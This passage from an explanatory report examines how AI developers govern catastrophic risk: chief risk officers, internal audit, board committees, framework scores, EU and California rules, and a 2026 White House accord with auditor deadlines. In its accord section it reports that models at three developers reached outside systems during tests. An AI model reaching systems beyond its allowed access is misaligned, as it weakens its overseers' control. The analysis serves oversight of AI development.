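The last objection is that the structures might reassure people without making anyone safer. Schuett cites Power's argument that being seen to undergo an audit can matter more to an organisation's legitimacy than the substance of the audit, and thinks the same might apply to internal audit. Yet he also tells developers that the first of them to set up an internal audit team would get most of the favourable publicity, which would give them a motive to set one up for show. Ellul and Yerramilli's main alternative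 hypothesis was that banks might appoint risk managers without real power merely to satisfy supervisors. Their results count against this for banks as a group, but do not rule it out at individual banks.

To judge whether the CRO and risk committee have real power, outsiders could ask how often the committee meets, whether the chief executive can dismiss the CRO without anyone else's approval, and whether the company has ever delayed a launch because of something the CRO or an auditor found.

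### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In all of these arrangements, the CRO and the auditors can only report to the board, so their influence depends on what the directors can do in response. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as CEO, they used a board's strongest power and tested how much it could achieve.

OpenAI's directors had an unusually strong formal position because a nonprofit governed the commercial arm, so they did not depend on ordinary shareholders for their seats. They reportedly believed that Altman had lied to them, though Schuett advises caution about such reports because many details were not public. The board had the legal right to remove him, but it lacked the support to make the decision last, and criticism inside the company and a public outcry brought him back.

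An internal audit report might have helped the directors by giving them specific, independent findings to show staff and the public, rather than only their own word. But this is speculation, and the staff might have wanted Altman back whatever the auditors had found. A CRO would have faced the same difficulty, as well as the difficulty of working for Altman every day.

Shortly afterwards OpenAI published its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which involves the board in certain safety decisions and lets it overrule senior management. Anthropic's equivalent policy requires board approval for any changes to it. Such powers may be more useful than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because directors can postpone one launch without throwing the whole company into turmoil. They would still need the chief executive and staff to go along with the delay, and OpenAI's board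 had quickly lost that kind of cooperation.

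## Have AI companies and governments adopted it?

Some AI developers have a senior officer for catastrophic risk, some have a board committee that oversees it, and a few mention internal audit. In 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, examined the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies and found that none described all three.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian company Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. On risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks the results, the median score was 20% and Anthropic again scored highest, with 49%. The table gives the results for the structures Schuett recommends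 and two related ones.

| Structure | Highest score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25%, the other eight 0% |
| Central risk team | Nvidia, 50% | Naver 25%, Magic 10%, the other nine 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Anthropic and G42 25%, Google DeepMind and xAI 10%, the other seven 0% |
| External audit | G42, 90% | Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% |
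| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%, the other nine 10% or less |

Some of the 25% scores are generous. Cohere got 25% because its chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist, whom Schuett would put in the first line of defense.

A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, whereas many of the methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet. If so, the know-how for appointing a CRO exists, and most developers lack one because they have not chosen to appoint one. But some of the best scores belong to companies behind the frontier, such as G42 in Abu Dhabi. These companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

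The scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct. Meta's board, for example, has an Audit & Risk Oversight Committee, but Meta's framework scored no more than 10% for board oversight because it did not describe such a committee's role. Neither the low score nor the committee's name shows whether Meta's directors discuss catastrophic risk.

### Anthropic's officer and OpenAI's committee

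Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the nearest thing to a CRO at any of the twelve companies. The officer approves decisions to train or deploy models, and so formally has more power than a bank's CRO, who can usually object to a decision but not block it. The officer also makes sure that the safety policy gets enough resources. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer, and complaints about the officer can go to the directors.

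The officer has less independence, however. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the post belonged to the first line or the second, but Anthropic's appointments suggest the first. In October 2024 it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and its chief architect. A chief science officer who doubts a model's safety has to challenge research he is partly responsible for.

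Under the policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer make the final decision on a release. They report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. The trust sees the evidence on safeguards before a model is released, and Anthropic consults it about changes to the policy, but a release doesn't need its approval. The trust's main power is over the board, because Anthropic designed it to eventually elect a majority of the directors.

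While SaferAI was finishing its study, Anthropic published a third version of the policy, which dropped the company's promise to pause development even if its competitors did not. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's lengthy explanation of the change with unexplained changes at other companies. The officer can enforce only what the policy still contains, so the officer's powers matter less after such a change.

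OpenAI has a strong board committee but no equivalent of a chief risk officer. Its staff send test results and plans for safeguards to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leaders then decide. The leaders can accept the remaining risk and can act without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above them and can demand reports and reverse their decisions.

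In September 2024 OpenAI announced that this committee, led by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, could delay a release until the company had dealt with the safety concerns. The committee gained firmer authority in October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to restructure. Delaware's terms let the committee halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. They also put the committee's chair on the nonprofit's board but not on the board of the company it controls, so that the chair has no duty to that company's shareholders.

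The committee still depends heavily on management for its information. OpenAI's framework scored 0% for both an executive risk officer and internal audit. The directors can stop a launch, but the framework gives them no executive or auditor whose specific job is to tell them when they should. They get some outside evidence because OpenAI requires third parties to validate its security controls.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

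Google DeepMind now discloses less about who makes decisions under its framework. The second version named three internal councils with a role in governance. The third version, from September 2025, replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Readers cannot tell from the new version who is told about a dangerous result, whether those people are independent of the product teams, or who could stop a release.

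Microsoft has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but its framework does not clearly define the job. The framework makes designated senior executives responsible for managing the risks, and all of it is within the scope of the company's independent internal audit. No other framework in the study scored as high for internal audit, but Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft's only half marks because the auditors might check only whether staff followed the procedure, not whether the safeguards work.

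Meta's framework mentioned a leadership team but no risk officer or internal auditors. Meta clearly committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The commitment could therefore lapse if a competitor had an equally dangerous model.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, weakened its promises during 2025. In February it committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. It promised to review its own compliance, without independent auditors, and described no regular risk reports to senior management or the board. Its strongest governance provision protects whistleblowers, including those who warn government agencies of an imminent threat to the public. Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides, but only after someone notices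 a problem and takes the personal risk of reporting it.

If a model crosses one of the danger thresholds in Amazon's framework, the evaluators tell the senior vice president for the team developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. The senior vice president has an obvious interest in the launch, so it matters who else receives the report, and the framework does not list any outside director as a recipient.

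### Rules in Europe and California

The European Union has come close to writing the three lines into its rules for AI. Its AI Act obliges companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning dangers that could spread widely through society. One way for a company to show that it complies is to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The safety and security chapter of the code divides responsibility for these risks into four roles:

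- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the board, such as a risk committee or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** goes to the executives who run the risky activities, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** goes to someone such as a chief audit executive, backed by an internal audit function or its equivalent.

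The code therefore names all three institutions that Schuett wants, but only as examples. A company that follows the whole arrangement is presumed to have met the commitment, but a company may divide the work differently if its structure calls for that. The ban on running research is the most demanding part. A chief science officer like Kaplan could not do the monitoring job under this arrangement, so Anthropic would need to give the job to someone else or argue that another division of duties works as well.

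Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these roles, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which can ask questions that outside readers cannot.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices they use to make sure they carry it out. It does not require a CRO, a risk committee or internal auditors. Developers must also set up an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives directors a source of information that does not depend on a research lead's goodwill, as Schuett wanted internal audit to do.

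A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. The fine is small for companies of this size. Because companies can be fined for breaking their promises, the rule may also lead them to make fewer promises, or to write "may" instead of "will".

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Before the accord, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

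Mascellino (2026) describes the accord's four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The table compares them with a bank's arrangements.

| Layer of the accord | Closest equivalent at a bank | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, and stop them from hacking other systems | First line | The reported terms do not ask the board to set a risk appetite |
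| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix problems | Internal audit, with some second-line work | The reported terms do not make the team independent of management |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls | External assurance | The three lines model leaves this outside the lines, while the accord makes it a layer of its own |
| An independent board committee that hears from the control teams and both sets of auditors | Risk committee and audit committee | One committee does both jobs |

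The reported terms do not mention a CRO or most of what a CRO does, such as comparing the company's total risk with the board's limit. The accord's internal team tests whether controls work, which is closer to auditing. If it tests them only after a launch, the accord does not assign anyone independent of the launch to question a result beforehand, as the CRO's team did in the invented example of the hacking filter. A company could fill this gap by having the team work before each release and giving its head direct access to the committee.

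In other respects the accord goes well beyond what the companies had written for themselves. Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and xAI each scored 10% or less for board risk committees in SaferAI's study, and OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored 0% for internal audit. All five have now agreed to a board committee and an internal checking team.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quoted them from a White House statement. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review whether it is complying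 with the accord.

These dates will show whether the companies have set up the structures, but not much about whether the structures work. The auditors may start a month before there are any minimum standards to test against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so the directors could hold their January meeting without any of their findings. The description of the internal team has also become looser. In September its task was to check that the controls worked, but in the December statement it is "to monitor model safety". A developer could say that its existing safety researchers already do that, but Schuett wants someone else to check those researchers' work.

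No law requires the companies to meet these dates. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A company that has already hired its auditors would have less reason to resist such a law.

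### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The accord calls for an independent auditor without defining one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that two companies could both keep this promise while paying for assessments of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might agree to exclude the most serious risks. Customers could then mistake a narrow favourable report for approval of the whole system.

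Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties to the developer, published methods and an independent review of their work. She also suggests formal accreditation where appropriate. She runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter entry requirements could bring it customers and keep out competitors. This conflict of interest is a reason for caution about her remedy, but her description of the gap is accurate.

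It is also unclear who would have the right skills. Desai says technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance firms know how to examine controls and evidence, but that neither kind of experience is enough for all of the work. Strict accreditation rules written by accountants might exclude the small research groups that are best at finding dangerous capabilities, while loose rules might admit evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model.

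The board committee has the same problem, although Desai says little about it. The reported terms of the accord contain nothing like the Federal Reserve's independence tests for the chair of a bank's risk committee. A developer could fill the committee with its early investors and call them independent because they are not employees.

### How companies kept their earlier pledges

Five of the accord's six signatories have made safety promises at the White House before. Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and eight more did so that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined them in 2024.

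*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

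Some companies that scored zero may guard their model weights well but have some reason not to publish the details. The pledges made at the 2024 summit in Seoul had a more visible result because they included a promise to publish a safety framework. Twelve companies had done so by the time of SaferAI's study, although the median framework earned only 18% of the available marks.

Most of what the accord asks for is, like protecting model weights, harder for outsiders to check than publishing a framework. Internal teams, auditors and board committees work in private, and the reported terms do not require companies to publish the auditors' findings. In January 2027 outsiders should be able to learn whether each company has hired an auditor, but not necessarily what the company let the auditor examine or whether the directors acted on the report.
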